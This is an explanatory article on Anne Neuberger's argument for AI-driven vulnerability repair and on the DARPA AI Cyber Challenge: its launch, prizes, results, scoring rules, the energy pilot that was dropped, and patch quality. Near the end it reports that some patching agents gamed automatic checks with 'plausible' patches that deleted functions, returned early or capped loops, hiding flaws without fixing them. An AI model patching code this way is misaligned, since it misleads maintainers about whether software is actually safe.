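# Anne Neuberger's case for AI in cyber defense and the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge

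## The argument and the launch of the contest, 2023

Anne Neuberger was US Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology from 2021 to 2025. She was the first person in that post, according to ICAS's *Biden Administration International Affairs Personnel Tracker*. She came to the White House from the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, where she had directed the cybersecurity organization, according to the Aspen Security Forum's short biography *Anne Neuberger*. In office she argued that artificial intelligence could put the defenders of computer systems ahead of attackers by finding and repairing flaws in widely used software faster than people can.

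The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) tested part of that argument. DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for ambitious long-range research, ran the contest with the health research agency ARPA-H from 2023 to August 2025. Teams had to build programs that find and repair flaws in real software without human help, and the contest ended with working systems.

### Flaws, patches and open-source code

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend, such as handing over passwords or shutting down. A patch is a change to the code that removes the vulnerability while keeping the program working. Keeping the program working is the hard part, since anyone can remove a flaw by deleting the feature that contains it. Security specialists call a flaw a zero-day if the people who maintain the software do not yet know about it, because they have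 had zero days to fix it.

Much of the code in question is open-source software, which anyone may read, use and change. A company that makes phones or control systems for power plants rarely writes its own code for compressing files or encrypting traffic, and instead uses a free library that already works. In its launch announcement, DARPA (2023) cited a Linux Foundation figure that open-source software is part of roughly 80% of modern software stacks, the layers of programs that run everything from cars to electrical grids. That is the share of stacks containing some open-source code, which is a weaker claim than 80% of all code. In the contest rules, *Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) Rules* (2024), DARPA went further and said that open-source software makes up most of the code running on US critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as power, water, hospitals and banking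 whose failure would harm a whole society.

Volunteers write much of this code. Each project has one or more maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. A flaw in a popular library is a flaw in every product that uses the library, and the maintainer who can fix the flaw at its source may be unpaid.

Finding such flaws by hand takes a long time. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), which announced the result of an earlier contest, called the work "effectively artisanal", with professionals searching through millions of lines of code. DARPA's example was Heartbleed, a bug in a widely used encryption library. It was in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it and circulated a fix in spring 2014, and it had left an estimated half million secure servers open to theft by then. DARPA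 also cited analysts' estimate that such flaws go unrepaired for ten months on average. Those figures are from 2016, but nobody at the 2023 launch suggested that the problem had been solved.

Fuzzing already automated part of the search for flaws by running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see which ones make it fail. An input that triggers a flaw is a proof of vulnerability, because it shows that the flaw is real and lets someone else reproduce it. But somebody has to write a harness, the small piece of code that feeds inputs to the program, and generated inputs often fail to reach code that runs only under unusual conditions. After a crash, a person still has to work out the cause and write the repair. A large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text and code that can read, explain and write both, could in principle help with all of this, so automatic repair looked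 more plausible in 2023 than it had a few years before.

### What Neuberger said

Most of Neuberger's case comes from a press call on August 8, 2023, the day before the launch, and from written statements to reporters. In the fullest version, in Cybersecurity Dive, she began by arguing that national security cannot exist without cybersecurity. She said there was "no magic one shot" that would secure the country. Defense always had to be one step ahead, she said, and the administration saw "the promise of AI in enabling" that.

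Neuberger told Reuters that malicious actors were already using AI to search for vulnerabilities faster and to build malicious software (*White House launches AI-based contest to secure government systems from hacks*, 2023). The contest was meant to gather a larger community of defenders who would use the companies' AI models to "race faster". Her argument was therefore partly defensive, since defenders who do without AI would fall behind attackers who have it anyway.

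This is a fairly modest claim about the future, since Neuberger promised only a lead that defenders would have to keep working to maintain. Accounts differed on who was ahead in 2023. Axios' *U.S. taps cyber pros to develop AI cybersecurity tools* reported that DARPA and the administration hoped to strengthen a "slight edge" that defenders already had. DARPA's *CGC*, a page about the 2016 contest, had described an "attacker-dominated status quo", and at the 2023 launch Perri Adams, the DARPA program manager in charge of AIxCC, said defenders could not protect critical infrastructure at the scale at which attackers were hitting it. Neuberger's reported statements do not make clear whether she had in mind keeping a small lead or closing a large gap.

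Neuberger's image of a race was part of the launch's common message. Adams used almost the same words on stage the next day, including keeping defense "one step ahead". Neuberger added the link to national security, the warning about attackers' use of AI, and an interest in using the results inside government.

She made a broader case on September 20, 2023, in a talk hosted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023). "If we leave it to humans, we may continue to have errors," she said. She argued that AI could help find and fix vulnerabilities more quickly, and that developers could also train it to write more secure code in the first place. AIxCC did not test the second idea, because the contest was about repairing existing code. She also recommended using AI to spot unusual patterns that might signal an attack.

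In the same talk she spoke of "significant promise" and "significant peril". She worried mainly about deepfakes, realistic fake images and video, which had little to do with software flaws, and wanted businesses to put visible or invisible watermarks on AI-generated content. Nextgov's *White House official tees up AI executive order* (2023) reported another concern from the event, that AI models had to be as safe as necessary before anyone used them, and stay that way, or the public would not trust them.

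### The argument in steps

Neuberger was talking to journalists and business people, and never set the case out formally. To get from "AI can read code" to "defense is one step ahead", though, it needs something like this:

1. AI finds vulnerabilities at scale, in more code and sooner than people can.
2. AI writes sound patches for them.
3. The patches get installed on the systems that people rely on.
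4. Defenders gain more from all this than attackers gain from the same technology.

Neuberger said that AI could find flaws faster and could also fix them, but in her reported statements she did not say how good the fixes would be. An unsound patch may stop one particular crash while leaving the flaw in place, or break a feature that somebody depends on, and a maintainer has to spend time discovering this. A tool that produced hundreds of such patches would make more work for volunteer maintainers.

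She only partly addressed installation. In FedScoop's *White House launches AI cyber challenge*, she said the administration looked forward to applying the winners' work "across the federal government". She was particularly interested in help with bugs in the energy grid and in transport signaling, to "not only find them, but fix them". She was talking about adopting tools, but a tool's patch does not repair a power station until a maintainer has reviewed and accepted it, companies that built the library into their products have shipped an update, and the operator has installed it, perhaps on equipment that cannot easily be shut down. The launch statements barely cover these steps.

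Neuberger's argument depends most on a premise she did not state, that AI helps defenders more than attackers. She said attackers were already using AI to look for vulnerabilities, so better searching cannot by itself put defense ahead. She acknowledged this a year later, when she told an audience that finding flaws "helps offense and defense", according to Federal News Network's *Biden admin pushing ‘promise’ of AI for cyber defense*.

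There are decent reasons to think defenders could come out ahead. A maintainer who accepts one patch can protect every user who updates, while an attacker has to break into targets separately. Maintainers can also search new code for flaws before they release it, when attackers have not yet had a chance to exploit it. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw and nobody's permission to use it. A published patch also helps attackers by revealing a flaw that remains on every machine whose owner has not yet updated. The premise that defenders would come out ahead, which nobody stated, therefore depends heavily on how quickly patches get from the project to users' machines, a step Neuberger only partly covered.

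Later research did not find that AI must favor either attackers or defenders. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), a literature review, collected nine proposed arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one, considered how AI might change each, and judged the field "too multifaceted for a single answer". *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the think tank CNAS, called the net advantage "not predetermined" and added that decisions about research and deployment can shape it. These findings weaken Neuberger's case as a forecast but lend it some support as a policy, since paying people to build defensive tools is such a decision, and the word she used in 2023 was "promise".

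### The launch at Black Hat

On August 9, 2023, Jeff Moss gave Adams the floor during his opening speech at Black Hat USA, a security conference in Las Vegas. Adams then announced the AI Cyber Challenge, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

DARPA designed the contest, with Adams as program manager. Rob McHenry, the agency's deputy director, said it followed the model of DARPA's Grand Challenge for unmanned vehicles, which set a hard public task, offered large prizes, and let a new community of competitors form around it. The closer forerunner was DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven autonomous systems attacked and defended custom-made software, and a system named Mayhem won. AIxCC also required full autonomy. *SoK*, a study of the contest by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), explains that AIxCC moved the task to real open-source projects written in C and Java and gave the teams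 LLMs to work with.

Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told reporters that the White House had asked DARPA to take on AI for cybersecurity, according to Engadget's *The White House's 'AI Cyber Challenge' aims to crowdsource national security solutions*. The White House also publicized the contest and tied it to its wider AI policy, including the voluntary safety commitments it had secured from seven AI companies the month before. As far as the reports show, Neuberger's role was to argue for the contest.

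Four AI companies, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to provide their models and expertise. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a project of the Linux Foundation, joined as adviser. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Launches Artificial Intelligence Cyber Challenge to Protect America's Critical Software* (2023) promised that OpenSSF would help ensure that the winning code was "put to use right away", and Adams said much the same. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF to Support DARPA on New AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC)* (2023) offered the teams guidance but made no such promise. Neuberger's argument depends on adoption, which this arrangement did little to secure.

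The announced prize money was $18.5 million (the White House said "almost $20 million"), with another $7 million for small businesses. Five semifinal winners would receive $2 million each, and the top three in the final would share $8.5 million. DARPA revised the plan several times over the following months, and by March 2024 it offered more money.

| | Plan of August 2023 | Rules of March 2024 |
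|---|---|---|
| Small businesses | Up to seven, $1 million each, through research proposals | Up to seven, $1 million each, through a contest of concept papers |
| Route to the semifinal | Qualifying event in spring 2024, up to 20 places | Open to all eligible registered teams |
| Semifinal, DEF CON 2024 | Up to five winners, $2 million each | Up to seven winners, $2 million each |
| Final, DEF CON 2025 | $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million | No change |
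| Total | $25.5 million | $29.5 million |
| Free release of the systems | A request to winners | A condition of semifinal and final prizes |

DEF CON is the large hacker convention that follows Black Hat in Las Vegas each August. Every team needed at least one US citizen or permanent resident, and government bodies could not enter. To win a prize in either round, a team's system also had to beat a baseline of the best publicly available technology for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

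The change in the table's last row probably helped Neuberger's argument most. At the launch, Adams said only that DARPA would ask winners to make their systems available for free. The 2024 rules gave finalists two weeks after the final to publish their systems under a recognized open-source license, and if they didn't, DARPA might publish the systems itself. The rules exempted outside commercial products that a system relied on. This exemption seems to cover the AI companies' models. If so, a volunteer maintainer could download a winning system for free but would still have to pay for the model it needed to work.

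McHenry expected the focus on open-source software to help everyone, saying "a rising tide lifts all boats". Attackers can benefit too, because an open license lets them download the same systems.

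## The semifinal and the plan to use the tools in the energy sector, 2024 to mid-2025

The teams submitted their systems in mid-July 2024, and DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 11. DARPA called these fully autonomous programs cyber reasoning systems. DARPA (2024) counted "nearly 40" of them, while Zhang and colleagues and Cybersecurity Dive put the number of teams at 42. The counts may differ because a few teams entered without delivering a system that DARPA could test.

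### The task and the results

Every system worked on the same five open-source projects. Three are written in C: the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and Android phones; Nginx, a web server; and SQLite, a small database built into phones and browsers. Two are written in Java: Jenkins, which developers use to build and test software automatically, and Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents. The organizers made copies of these projects that nobody outside the contest used, planted realistic synthetic vulnerabilities in them, and ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

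Andrew Carney, by then the program manager, described the conditions in SIGNAL Media's *AI Cyber Challenge Prepares for Final Battle*. Each team had four hours per challenge and a budget of $100, and had to use commercial LLMs. To score, a system had to submit an input that crashed the program, then a patch.

Together, the systems found 22 of the planted flaws and patched 15. They found flaws in all five projects and patched flaws in four. Eleven of the patches were for C code and four for Java. DARPA did not say how many flaws it had planted, as DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* pointed out, so outsiders could not tell whether 22 was most of them or a small fraction.

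In the 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of the 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 25% of the total, taking two hours on average to produce a patch. The total of 59 comes from Carney's slides for the final a year later, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) misleadingly described the 25% as a share of the vulnerabilities "identified". It is a share of all 59, and the systems patched about two-thirds of the flaws they found. In the 2025 final, the discovery rate was 86%.

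These are pooled figures. A flaw counted as found if any of about 40 systems found it, whereas a maintainer would probably run one system, or perhaps two. The results for individual systems must have been lower, and the bar for reaching the final suggests they were much lower. According to AIxCC's own dashboard, a top-seven team had to have found more than one vulnerability in more than one class of coding error, a condition that two flaws would have met. The published results also include no human baseline, so they cannot support Neuberger's argument that AI is faster than people.

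The most persuasive result was unplanned: Team Atlanta's system found a real flaw in SQLite that years of audits had missed. The organizers reported it, and SQLite's maintainers fixed it in less than a week. The *Almanack* credits the discovery with inspiring Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, to look into the same techniques. It was a single flaw, in a project whose maintainers respond quickly, and people handled everything after the discovery. Still, it was the first time in the contest that an AI system's work had led to a repair in software that people use.

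David Wheeler of OpenSSF, the contest's adviser, told a security mailing list that he thought the approach was promising. Wheeler (2024) wrote in *AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) semi-final results from DEF CON 32 (2024)* that tools that automatically find and fix vulnerabilities would be useful "if they're good enough!!"

Seven teams each received $2 million and a place in the final, though the launch plan had allowed for up to five. Team Atlanta combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities. Trail of Bits and Theori were security firms, and the research company SIFT ran Lacrosse. Universities led Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain.

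### A scoring rule that held back repair

Another problem with the patch figure is that a team could earn credit for a patch in the semifinal only if its own system had first submitted a proof of vulnerability for that flaw. Zhang and colleagues call this rule a design flaw because it disadvantaged systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery.

The 25% measures finding and fixing flaws together, so it probably understates how well the systems could fix flaws that somebody else had found. A system that could write a sound patch whenever it was given a crashing input, but rarely found such inputs itself, would have scored almost nothing, even if a rival had already produced the input it needed.

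That matters outside the contest too, since maintainers often have the crash report already. Jeff Diecks, who managed OpenSSF's work on the contest, wrote in *AIxCC Semifinals at DEF CON Showcase AI's Potential* (2024) that maintainers have plenty of potential issues to investigate, and that the systems were valuable because they delivered a patch along with instructions for reproducing the problem. A system that only repaired flaws would still have been useful to maintainers. But no maintainer had to judge the 15 patches, because the planted flaws existed only in DARPA's copies. A public scoring algorithm rated the patches, and the organizers verified the results.

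For the final, the organizers tested every patch against the proofs from all the teams. Zhang and colleagues describe a second weakness. Each project in the semifinal had its own setup, and the teams spent a lot of engineering effort just getting the challenges to run. The organizers dealt with this in the final by using the common format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects.

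### Neuberger at DEF CON

On August 9, Neuberger held a 45-minute public conversation at DEF CON with Jeff Moss, the convention's founder. The program entry, DEF CON's *Fireside Chat with DNSA Anne Neuberger* (2024), listed subjects including AI, quantum computing, and how hackers could help improve policy. Mitchell (2024), in *Top U.S. cyber officials embrace AI for hunting system vulnerabilities*, reported that in separate appearances at the convention, she and Jen Easterly, then director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), enthusiastically endorsed using AI to root out flaws.

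In an interview for Axios' *Inside the U.S. competition to create AI security tools* (2024), Neuberger said the goal was for defenders to adopt AI faster than attackers, or at least as fast. Accepting an equal pace made this a slightly lower target than her 2023 goal of keeping defense one step ahead. A contest cannot show whether defenders will meet the target, because that depends on how quickly they start using the tools.

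Neuberger planned for the energy sector to adopt the tools first. She said the White House was working with the Department of Energy to find ways for energy companies to run some of the tools on the open-source code in their networks. She hoped this would build enough trust for companies to let the tools examine their proprietary code later. That order makes sense, since a company risks little by letting an outside tool read code that is already public.

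It was also her most concrete answer so far to how patches would reach the systems people rely on. A power company that scans the libraries it runs can learn which of its machines are exposed. But it still needs a fix, so it must either wait for the maintainer and the vendor or maintain its own modified copy of the code indefinitely.

Finding new flaws may not be the main difficulty. In a talk at the same DEF CON, Kathleen Fisher, who ran the DARPA office responsible for this research, cited an assessment by the software company Synopsys that found at least one known vulnerability in 84% of the industrial codebases it examined. A known flaw often has a patch that somebody has not installed, and a better tool for finding flaws would not fix that.

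A month later, at the Billington Cybersecurity Conference in Washington, Neuberger said the early results were so promising that the administration was launching a pilot to find and fix vulnerabilities in the energy sector. DARPA had not yet published the total of 59, so her audience could not check how promising the results were. She said China and Russia were looking for zero-days in US energy systems, and that the pilot would test whether AI could generate patches "much, much more quickly", Federal News Network reported. She also wanted the administration's next cybersecurity order to cover AI for analyzing logs, writing more secure code and patching existing flaws.

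At the same conference, Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, sounded less hopeful about patching. He said the government had spent years yelling "into the wind" for companies to patch, and that CISA would rather have manufacturers sell more secure products in the first place.

Carney dismissed the worry that adversaries would use the contest's systems once the teams released them. He told SIGNAL Media about a study of nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities, of which the most active ransomware groups had exploited only four, and concluded that attackers already had enough flaws to use. That is reasonable for criminals, who need only a few reliable ways in. But it does not address the danger Neuberger had described, because a state looking for unknown flaws in power systems could make good use of a free tool that finds them.

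### The energy pilot becomes law

President Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on January 16, 2025, four days before he left office. Section 6 required the Secretary of Energy to launch a pilot program on using AI to defend energy infrastructure (Federal Register, 2025). The Secretary had to coordinate with DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, involve private companies as appropriate, and assess the pilot afterward. In its fact sheet, the White House (2025) called the pilot a public/private partnership and said it had chosen energy as one of the sectors where attacks could affect people's daily lives.

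The order required the Department of Energy to launch the pilot within 180 days of the end of the 2025 AIxCC contest. DARPA announced the winners on August 8, 2025, so the deadline would have fallen in early February 2026. That was well over a year after Neuberger had said that the administration was "now" launching a pilot.

The section did not require the department to use the contest's systems. The pilot "may include" vulnerability detection, automatic patch management and the detection of unusual activity, both on ordinary computers and on operational technology, the equipment that controls physical machinery. The department could have complied by only monitoring networks for suspicious behavior, without patching anything. Still, the timing and DARPA's role make it fairly clear that the drafters had the contest's systems in mind.

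Axios' *Biden cyber legacy defined by AI, China and software security* (2025) says Neuberger "spearheaded" the order. AFP's *US executive order seeks to shore up cyber defenses* (2025) reports that she presented it to the press and said "we" had spent seven months reviewing hacking incidents to see how the attackers had got in. The work therefore began around June 2024, before the semifinal, so the contest's results cannot have prompted the order as a whole, though they may well have prompted the pilot. None of these accounts credits her personally with the pilot clause, but she had described such a pilot in public four months earlier.

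Neuberger knew that the next administration would have to carry out the order. Friedman (2025) reported in Inside Cybersecurity that she saw it as a way to "repay the favor", since the first Trump administration had also acted on cybersecurity in its final days. In her exit interview with Axios, she said she hoped much of her team's work would remain intact because cybersecurity had mostly stayed nonpartisan.

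### The new administration removes it

The requirement for the pilot was in force for less than five months, and the pilot did not have to begin in that time. On June 6, 2025, two months before the AIxCC final, President Trump signed Executive Order 14306, which replaced the AI section of Biden's order. The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) kept the opening sentence on AI's potential to transform cyber defense almost word for word. It dropped most of the tasks that followed, as well as the second sentence, which said that the government "must accelerate the development and deployment of AI".

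| AI provision in Order 14144 | After Order 14306 |
|---|---|
| Energy Department pilot after AIxCC | Removed |
| Defense Department program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense | Removed |
| Priority funding for new labeled datasets | Removed |
| Priority for research on four topics, including the security of AI-generated code | Removed |
| Opening existing cyber defense datasets to academic researchers | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |
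| Tracking and managing vulnerabilities in AI software | Kept, due November 1, 2025 |

The last item concerns flaws in AI systems themselves, not the use of AI to find flaws in other software. None of the provisions that would have used AI for cyber defense survived.

The administration gave no reason specific to the pilot. The White House said in its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Reprioritizes Cybersecurity Efforts to Protect America* (2025), that the new order refocused AI cybersecurity work on "identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship". But Section 6, from which the order struck the pilot, did not deal with speech or online content, and vulnerability detection was the first use it listed for the pilot. Taken at face value, the stated reason is an argument for keeping the pilot. CyberScoop suggested that the remark might refer to a report in which congressional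 Republicans accused the Biden administration of using AI to promote censorship. The White House did not immediately respond to CyberScoop's questions.

A more general complaint in the same fact sheet fits better. The White House accused the previous administration of micromanaging technical decisions that departments and agencies could make better themselves, because they can weigh the costs. That objection could apply to an order that makes one department run a particular pilot by a fixed date.

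In *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*, the law firm Jenner & Block called the removal of the AI provisions a "dramatic turn" for an administration that otherwise embraced the technology. The firm suggested that the White House, which was drafting its own AI action plan, may have wanted to clear away the old policy first. Alternatively, it may have preferred less prescriptive orders, in which case agencies remained free to do the same work voluntarily.

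Some of the plan did go ahead in other forms. In June 2026, the same administration signed an order that, as S&P Global reported, gave infrastructure operators a central channel for working with the government and AI companies to patch flaws. By that November, Energy Department officials were saying AI was helping them find vulnerabilities in the grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

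But when the finalists' systems were ready in August 2025, the order no longer required the Energy Department to try AI tools with power companies or assess how the trial went. The department therefore no longer had a deadline for finding out whether a utility could use AI to patch the software it runs.

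## The final round, August 2025

The scored part of the final began on June 26, 2025, and ran for about 143 hours, during which nobody could intervene in the systems. The seven finalists' systems worked through 53 challenges taken from real C and Java projects, including the network tool curl, the traffic analyzer Wireshark and software for handling medical data. Forty-eight of the challenges counted toward the score. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on commercial LLMs, or roughly $2,500 per challenge, compared with $100 in the semifinal. DARPA announced the results at DEF CON on August 8.

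### From source code to patch

According to *ATLANTIS*, Team Atlanta's report on its system (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), each challenge was either a whole project, with a 12-hour deadline, or a recent change to a project, with a 6-hour deadline. Up to eight challenges could arrive at once. The organizers supplied harnesses for the scored challenges, so no system had to write its own.

One planted flaw that Zhang and colleagues discuss was in Apache Commons Compress, a Java library that packs and unpacks archives. Such a library has to check the file names inside an archive, because a name that points outside the destination folder could overwrite files elsewhere on the machine. The flaw let an attacker get a hostile name past the check by writing it in URL encoding, the percent codes used in web addresses.

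Every system ran fuzzers on many processors in parallel. Ordinary fuzzing missed this flaw because random changes to an archive almost never produce a file name that is both correctly encoded and hostile. Most teams also had an LLM read the code. Typically the LLM listed suspicious places, a filter discarded the unlikely ones, and an agent (an LLM that can run tools and try again) tried to trigger the flaw. Most agents wrote a short Python script to generate the input instead of writing the input directly. Five teams passed their agents' failed inputs back to the fuzzers, hoping that a random change would make one of them cause a crash.

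When an input made the program fail, the system reran it to confirm the failure, checked that it was not a duplicate, and submitted it as a proof of vulnerability.

To repair a flaw, an agent read the crash report, searched the code for the cause and wrote a change. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the proof to see whether it still caused a crash, and usually ran the project's own tests to see whether anything else had broken. If a check failed, the agent got the error and tried again. For the Commons Compress flaw, the right change was to decode the name before checking it. The system then submitted the patch and linked it to the proof, so that a maintainer would receive a single report on the flaw.

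Team Atlanta and Trail of Bits, who finished first and second, differed over how much of the work to give to LLMs. Team Atlanta's Atlantis ran several independent bug-finding modules and eight patching agents, because the team believed any technique that contributed something unique was worth including. Trail of Bits wrote in *AIxCC finals* (2025), its comparison of the finalists, that Team Atlanta was the only team it knew of that used custom models with extensive extra training on C code.

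Trail of Bits' Buttercup followed a fixed sequence of small steps and called an LLM only where ordinary tools were inadequate. It also avoided the most powerful reasoning models. Trail of Bits still spent $21,100 on LLMs, which was over half of its total spending and more than any team except Team Atlanta. It spent much less on computing than Team Atlanta, $18,500 compared with $73,900.

### The scoring

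Repair was worth more than discovery. Under AIxCC's *AFC Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. The organizers also sent out bug reports, some of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for judging one correctly. All these values fell steadily to half by the deadline:

value = maximum × (0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time))

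Linking a proof to its patch earned half their combined value, and tying both to one of the organizers' bug reports added 3 points. A link that included a report could earn at most 0.5 × (2 + 6) + 3 = 7 points, and a wrong link lost the same amount. Without a bug report, a system that found, patched and linked a flaw immediately got 12 points (2 for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link), while the same work done at the last moment earned 6.

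A patch no longer needed a proof of the flaw from the same system, but it had to stop every crash that any team's or the organizers' proofs could cause through that flaw. The guide also banned "superman" defenses, unrealistic patches that hide a problem. Its example was a program that releases the same piece of memory twice, which a system could "fix" by making the program never release memory.

To discourage guessing, the organizers multiplied each challenge score by

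1 − (1 − r)^4

where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were correct. At 90% accuracy the loss is negligible. At 50% it is 6%, and at 40% it is 13%.

This penalty decided second place. On the scoreboard in Carney's slides, Theori's points add up to 227.0 before the penalty and Trail of Bits' to 220.0. But only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, against 89% for Trail of Bits. After the penalty, Theori had 210.7 points and Trail of Bits had 219.4, a reversal that cost Theori $1.5 million in prize money. Applying the formula once to Theori's overall 44% would have deducted about 22 points instead of 16. The deduction was smaller because the organizers applied the formula to each challenge separately, and Theori's incorrect submissions came mostly in bursts on a few challenges.

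The penalty looks lenient from a maintainer's point of view. The organizers rejected about two-thirds of the patches they counted for Theori, but the team lost 7% of its score and still came third. A volunteer who had to read all those patches might well have stopped using the tool.

### Results and costs

Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. DARPA first reported 70 planted flaws and later corrected the number. It also wrote that the teams had patched 68% of the vulnerabilities "identified", repeating the confusion in its semifinal figure. The 43 patched flaws are 68% of all 63 planted, but 80% of the 54 found.

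The discovery rate in the semifinal was 37%. Better systems surely account for some of the rise, but they also had more time and far more money in the final.

| Team | Score | Correct proofs | Correct patches | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 |
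| Shellphish | 135.9 | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 |

The proof and patch counts are calculated from the accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues give, which exclude duplicates. Trail of Bits (2025) reported the same totals for itself, 28 flaws found and 19 patched. Teams could also score points for real flaws, so some of the counts may include them. A maintainer running only the best system would have found at most 43 of the planted flaws, compared with 54 for all the systems combined, and would have had correct patches for at most 31.

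Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Theori took the three prizes.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The figure is much less informative than it looks because Carney's slides define it as the cost per successful submission of any kind, so a correct verdict on a bug report counts as much as a patch. It probably also includes duplicates. The teams spent $359,000 in total, enough for about 2,360 successes at $152 each, but the accuracy rates imply only about 430 correct submissions without duplicates. Lacrosse alone produced more than 1,200 proofs for a single flaw.

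Each team's spending per correct patch is a more useful measure. It was about $3,300 for Team Atlanta, $2,100 for Trail of Bits and $1,600 for Theori, including the cost of finding the flaws. These amounts are still well within the range of bounties, but they leave out the work of sorting good patches from bad ones, which would have been considerable with Theori's system.

### The real flaws

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18 of them, six in C and 12 in Java, and 11 patches, all for Java code. Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted ten flaws in C and 15 in Java across ten projects, with 12 of the 25 patched. Neither explains the difference, but the most likely reason is that DARPA published its count while the organizers were still reporting flaws to maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues worked from data that the organizers kept updating.

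In *Hack to the Future*, an account of the follow-up published by OpenSSF, Woeste reports a third and still higher count of 27 issues from the final, all reproduced by the security firm Ada Logics. Some were not security problems. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Office documents, warns users that processing a document can cause any type of exception, so it does not treat a file that merely causes one as an attack. Maintainers had already fixed some of the other issues.

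All three counts use the contest's definition of a vulnerability, which was any flaw that let an input crash the program through a harness. A crash may give an attacker a way in, or it may just be a nuisance. The safest claim is that the systems found about 25 real bugs, some of which were vulnerabilities.

### What separated the teams

The study by Zhang and colleagues is the best account of why the scores came out as they did, because they had the code of all seven systems and the organizers' data. But they had a stake in the subject, since the group includes members of Team Atlanta, All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, as well as staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organized the contest for DARPA. ARPA-H and a gift from Team Atlanta funded the work. They do, however, report their own teams' failures in some detail.

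They concluded that reliability explains most of the gap in scores. Team Atlanta kept scoring throughout the run. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on but then nearly stopped scoring, probably because Wireshark took up about a terabyte of disk space once compiled. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory and never recovered. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's submission code lost the team most of its patch points, which is why it had 41 correct proofs but only three correct patches. Even Team Atlanta's system failed silently on every Apache POI challenge. After its win, Team Atlanta wrote that balancing innovation with stability had been its greatest challenge.

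Many of the flaws were not especially hard to find. In the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 planted flaws using plain parallel fuzzing without any LLM. They found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They estimated that a system reliably combining plain fuzzing with a simple patching agent would have finished in the top three.

LLMs still made a difference. Together, the finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that plain fuzzing missed, and three of the teams had added little to basic fuzzing except LLMs. The LLMs were most useful when a challenge pointed to a recent change or when the input had to follow a complicated format such as PDF. They did worse when reaching the flaw required performing several encryption steps correctly.

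Some of the planted flaws were also rather artificial. The organizers added a handler for an invented protocol to curl, according to the lead developer's *AIxCC curl details* (daniel.haxx.se, 2025). A few other flaws were backdoors that contained the word "flag", which a system could fix by deleting them.

With those qualifications, the final is good evidence for Neuberger's claim that AI can find flaws at scale, at least for crashes in C and Java code that already has harnesses. Like the semifinal, it had no human baseline, so it cannot show whether AI finds these flaws sooner than people do.

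### How good the patches were

Automatic checks can show that a patch stops a known crash and passes the project's tests. In *PATCHISLAND*, a paper on Team Atlanta's patching system, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) call such a patch "plausible" and reserve "correct" for one that removes the cause of the crash. During development, they noticed that some of their agents quickly produced plausible patches by removing a function or making it return early. They ran agents with better records first, so that the fast but less reliable ones would not always produce the first plausible patch.

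Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general coding agent) and MultiRetrieval (one of Team Atlanta's agents), to see how often plausible patches are wrong. Each agent received a working proof and a crash report for every planted flaw. Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 of the 63 flaws, but human reviewers judged 20 of those patches (38%) wrong. They also judged 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 passing patches (46%) wrong.

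Several of the planted flaws in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, made the program loop forever on a malformed document. A common mistake in fixing them was to limit the number of passes through the loop. The program then stops, so the proof no longer works and the tests pass. But the underlying fault remains, and a legitimate document that needs more passes than the limit allows may no longer open properly.

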